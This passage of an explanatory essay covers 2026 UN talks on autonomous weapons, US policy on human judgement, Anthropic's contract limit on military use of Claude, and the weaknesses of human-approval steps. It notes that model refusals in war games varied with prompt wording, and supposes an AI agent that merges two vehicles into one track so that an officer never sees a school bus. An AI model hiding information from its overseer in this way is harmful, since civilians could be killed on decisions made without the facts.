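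This defence would weaken as machines got better at recognising surrender. If a machine could one day do so more reliably than soldiers, the Red Cross would have to rely on the moral argument alone, and the tank crews are a problem for that argument.

### The case for keeping the existing law

Russia argued most bluntly against new rules at the September preparatory meeting. Its representative said that the law of war already fully applies to weapons that use AI, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

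The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient, though its statement at that meeting was more conciliatory. The US praised the agreed description of the weapons and the paragraphs on control and judgement. It wanted the group to keep working out how existing law applies to these weapons, with more time, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

The argument has some merit, because aiming at civilians is illegal whether the weapon is a rifle, a missile or a learned system, and the commander who orders it is responsible. A special rule for autonomous weapons might also ban one that would have hit fewer civilians than the alternative. But existing law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a learned system before using it, or how long he may leave it running. Austria warned that without a common answer there would be a "myriad of national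 approaches". States also aren't all bound by the same treaties. Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, although much of it binds them as customary law.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

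It also does not define "appropriate". The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the Geneva experts that the right level varies between weapons, between kinds of warfare and between the functions of a single weapon. It also distinguished judgement from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but exercise little judgement if he only presses a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike.

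That is a good point against many proposals for human control, and it applies to the directive as well. A commander who switches on a weapon for a day may have thought hard about the mission or hardly at all, and the word "appropriate" gives an outsider no way to tell which. The directive's reviews and tests are probably more useful, because officials can check whether they took place.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

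Support for a treaty grew during 2026. By September, 76 states wanted negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. In October, 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine, including China, abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports.

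The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

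Much of the bargaining happened behind closed doors. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He traces how the proposal changed:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
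| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, both powers weakened the text during the week, but it was Russia that reportedly refused to accept the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the last hours. Løvold is an advocate and may have chosen details that suit his case. The Cyprus Mail independently describes hours of arguing over a few words, ending after four in the morning.

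The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028. When it ends, the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

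Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may be a bigger defeat for the treaty's supporters than losing "negotiate". Experts can draft a complete set of rules while "elaborating" an instrument, but the mandate no longer commits anyone to the kind of agreement that would include the Red Cross's two bans. Any party can also block the result in 2028, as it could have blocked a treaty.

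The majority could negotiate elsewhere, for instance in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Governments did something similar with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting ban, though Russia and the United States did not. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against leaving the CCW, because fragmented talks could deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main producers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons, but it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

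### A limit written into a contract

In early 2026, while diplomats were still arguing, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, refused to drop a term that barred the US military from using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The US defence department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and objected to a supplier deciding what its forces could do. Davidovic lists the dispute among the events that revealed how widely the US military was using language models and planning to use them.

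Anthropic's stated objection to these weapons was that today's models aren't reliable enough to run them, not that letting a machine kill is always wrong. The restraint came from a contract term rather than from the model. Claude might refuse a particular request, but the war games showed how much such refusals can depend on the wording of a prompt. The contract term applies regardless of the prompt's wording or language.

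In terms of the drone example, the company was imposing a constraint, and the department wanted the law to be the only one. Each had a reasonable complaint about the other. Lawful use is a weak standard for a new technology if the law leaves so much to each state's judgement. But nobody elected Anthropic, and the people who might be killed have no more influence over its contracts than over the Pentagon's directives. A contract also binds only one supplier, so the customer can look for another. And it leaves open what counts as "fully" autonomous, which could depend on whether somebody clicks a button.

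### Judgement or a signature

The Geneva experts' description covers weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, would fall outside that description because a person approved every name, even if he took only 20 seconds. An army could therefore exempt a new system from the rules by adding an approval step, even if it doesn't expect the person approving to think about the decision. But an autonomous gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea would have to meet every requirement.

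This is a serious weakness in the current approach, and stricter wording about control would not fix it. The agents Davidovic warns about raise a related problem even when a human is in charge. Suppose a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker measures 38. Such an agent might treat the readings as one vehicle seen from different angles and show only one on the officer's map. If there are two vehicles, and one is a school bus, the officer will approve or reject a strike without knowing that the bus exists. Davidovic considers a ban on using these agents in this way, but rejects it as unrealistic.

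A rule requiring human control can secure the conditions for moral judgement, though no rule can guarantee that a person thinks well. The person needs information that doesn't all come from the system under review, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse without being punished for slowing things down. The limits on area, duration and targets serve the same purpose for weapons that act alone by restricting them to situations that somebody has considered.

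An armed force could also test whether its officers scrutinise the targets they approve. During an exercise, it could slip 100 fake targets into the queue, some wrongly identified and others correctly identified but surrounded by families, and count how many the officers reject. If they approve 95, the human review is a formality. If they reject the mistaken identities but approve the targets surrounded by families, they are checking the software's facts and leaving the moral judgement to whoever set the casualty limit.
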